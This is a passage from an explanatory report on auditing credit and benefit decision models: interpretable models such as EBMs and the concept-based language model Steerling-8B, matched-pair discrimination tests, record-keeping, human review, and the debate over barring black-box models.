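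A readable rule may also make little sense. One pair table in the EBM assigned a higher default risk to people with high salaries and small loans than to people with low salaries and large loans, which Schwartz and colleagues consider contrary to basic financial reasoning. The table only corrects the separate curves for salary and loan size, which both ran in the expected direction, so the total may still be sensible. A reader has to add up all three parts to find out. The problem was at least visible, and fixing it would sacrifice little performance, since including up to nine such tables had improved performance by at most 0.4%.

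A fraud scorecard from Lumadjeng and colleagues adds a point for one value of a customer's recorded sex. In the original equation, sex had about a fiftieth of the strongest input's weight. The conversion to points gave the strongest condition five points and every other remaining condition at least one, which made sex ten times as important relative to the strongest input. Anyone could see the discrimination if a company used this card to make decisions, but if the company kept using the equation and published the card as an explanation, the card would be another misleading post-hoc account because it would overstate the weight given to sex.

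### Language models built to be interpretable

Nobody can print a language model on a card. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to build readable parts into one from the start. Their team at the company Guide Labs created a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. The score of each possible output token y is an exact sum:

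score(y) = Σ (contribution of concept c to y) + remainder.

A reviewer can read the contributions, suppress a concept and see how the output changes. The model was also trained on text with missing words, so removing a word does not give it an unfamiliar kind of input, as SHAP can.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer did not grow with model size. The leading commercial models are far beyond the range of those experiments, so it is uncertain whether this would hold for them.

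Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and they warn that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the concept's contribution would be exact. Similarly, a concept labelled "employment history" in a lender's model could carry information about an applicant's origin, so a reviewer would still have to test the model's decisions.

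Another approach is to keep the language model out of the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes using a language model only to extract facts from a benefit claim. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, would then determine eligibility. A claimant could dispute a particular fact or link. The weak point is the extraction, which Leonelli lists among the unsolved problems. If the language model misreads a payslip, the eligibility result can be wrong even if the network calculates correctly.

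### Testing the decisions

A reviewer can find discrimination without an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the bank adds birthplace as a fifth input to the original loan model, raising the risk score by 1 for applicants born abroad. If the refused applicant was born abroad, the Shapley value for birthplace against the all-clear profile is 1. This is the smallest of the five values, so a letter with four reasons would omit it. Changing only the birthplace would also not reverse this refusal.

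The reviewer now submits each of the 16 profiles twice, changing only the birthplace. In thirteen pairs, both applications get the same decision. In the other three, the bank lends only to the applicant born in the country. Those three profiles all have a delinquency and many inquiries, but none has both a short history and high utilisation. With these 32 queries, the reviewer can prove that birthplace changes decisions.

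Real files have too many possible profiles to test, so the reviewer has to sample them. If birthplace matters in 3 of every 16 cases, a reviewer who tests 20 random pairs will miss it less than 2% of the time. If it matters in one case in 1,000, the reviewer needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding it.

Comparing matched pairs would not reveal the discrimination if the bank replaced birthplace with a postcode that perfectly predicts it, but comparing groups would. The table assumes that each of the four original facts holds for half of each group, independently of the others, and that the original score gives the true risk of default.

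| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants refused | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Share refused among those who would have repaid | 5.5% | 20.9% |

The second row is stronger evidence than the first, because unequal refusal rates could reflect unequal risk, but it is harder to obtain. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a random sample of them. Similarly, a benefits office would need to investigate a random sample of the claims its model did not flag. Both rows require knowing each person's group, which lenders often do not record. Neither row establishes whether a difference between groups is unlawful.

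A third test is to re-run a disputed case with corrected data. In the earlier example, the applicant's file contained a false delinquency and a wrong card limit, but the letter mentioned only the delinquency. If the reviewer gives the applicant every recorded input to check, the applicant can find both errors. Correcting only the delinquency would not change the bank's refusal, but correcting both errors lowers the original score to −3.5, and the bank lends.

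For the matched pairs and the re-run, the reviewer must be able to submit files to the model the bank actually uses, but does not need its source code. To check that the bank has not supplied a cleaner copy for the test, the reviewer can re-run a sample of past cases and compare the results with the decisions the bank sent out.

### Records of the model and the case

To repeat a past decision, a reviewer needs the inputs as they were that day, the version of the model and the threshold. Changing the threshold can reverse a decision even if the model stays the same.

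Baesens and colleagues warn that models trained in advance, such as TabPFN-3, make record-keeping harder. A supplier can change the model or its software, and each prediction also depends on the past cases the lender feeds in. An applicant's score could therefore change even if the lender rebuilds nothing. Baesens and colleagues want developers to keep numbered versions of models and settings and to document where the data came from. They also want each lender to test the model on its own customers, because good results elsewhere may not carry over.

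Records should also include known faults. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, but it underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank that switched to TabPFN-3 and kept its old probability limit could approve riskier applicants than it intended.

Bordt and colleagues note that the draft of the EU's AI Act already called for technical documentation, logs and information about accuracy and foreseeable risks. These records let a reviewer reconstruct a decision, but the organisation under review produces them, so the reviewer should check them by re-running the system.

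### A fresh decision by a person

A person who reads the file can consider facts the model never received. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which leaves out the seriousness of the current offence. Judges are supposed to weigh it themselves, but she suspects that many do not know it is missing. A loan officer reviewing a refusal likewise needs to know what the score already covers, or they may count a delinquency twice.

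The review adds nothing if the officer confirms the score without checking the file. A high confirmation rate does not prove that this is happening, because the score may usually be right. A better check is for an auditor to plant errors in the officer's queue, for example 40 refusals that were each caused by a wrong card limit, with a statement showing the correct limit attached. An officer who upholds 38 of them is probably not reading the files. The bank can also have officers record a decision and their own reasons before they see the score.

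Fresh decisions by officers take time, and the officers may be inconsistent or prejudiced. An auditor can test officers with matched pairs too, though they may notice that two files are nearly identical.

### Whether to bar black boxes from some decisions

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black-box model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if a society is unwilling to allow the owner of a black box any discretion, it must forbid the black box.

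The strongest case for barring black-box models rests on who is harmed by their mistakes. Rudin points out that a prisoner can spend extra years in prison because of a wrong entry in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. The prisoner may have no way to find the error. Audits examine only a sample of cases and depend on access that the organisation may resist giving, whereas a published rule lets everyone check their own result. On credit data, the best readable models often score at most one point of AUC lower than black-box models.

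Opponents can answer that a less accurate model also harms applicants, who can't see its mistakes either. Given 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rank about 764 correctly and logistic regression about 715. Some of the people logistic regression ranks wrongly are good borrowers whom a bank would refuse. TabPFN-3 also led when it had only 750 past cases to learn from, which matters for new kinds of loan. Bordt and colleagues themselves worry that excluding neural networks from fields such as health care could hinder innovation if other safeguards would be enough. Rudin concedes that too broad a rule could discourage companies from taking part. Leonelli adds that her advice assumed a choice between readable and opaque models that no longer exists in many fields, because no decision tree can do what a language model does.

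Rudin's stronger rule applies only if someone finds an equally accurate readable model, so much depends on who makes the comparison. A lender that tries only logistic regression may report an accuracy gap that an EBM would close. Regulators would also have to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as equal, and whether a model with 2,278 table cells counts as readable.

For credit decisions based on tabular data, the evidence supports at least the weaker proposal. Building a readable model for comparison costs a lender little and would let regulators see how much accuracy the black box adds. An outright ban is easiest to defend where a refused person has only the explanation to go on, because reviewers may not query the model, nobody has stored the inputs, and the official always follows the score.
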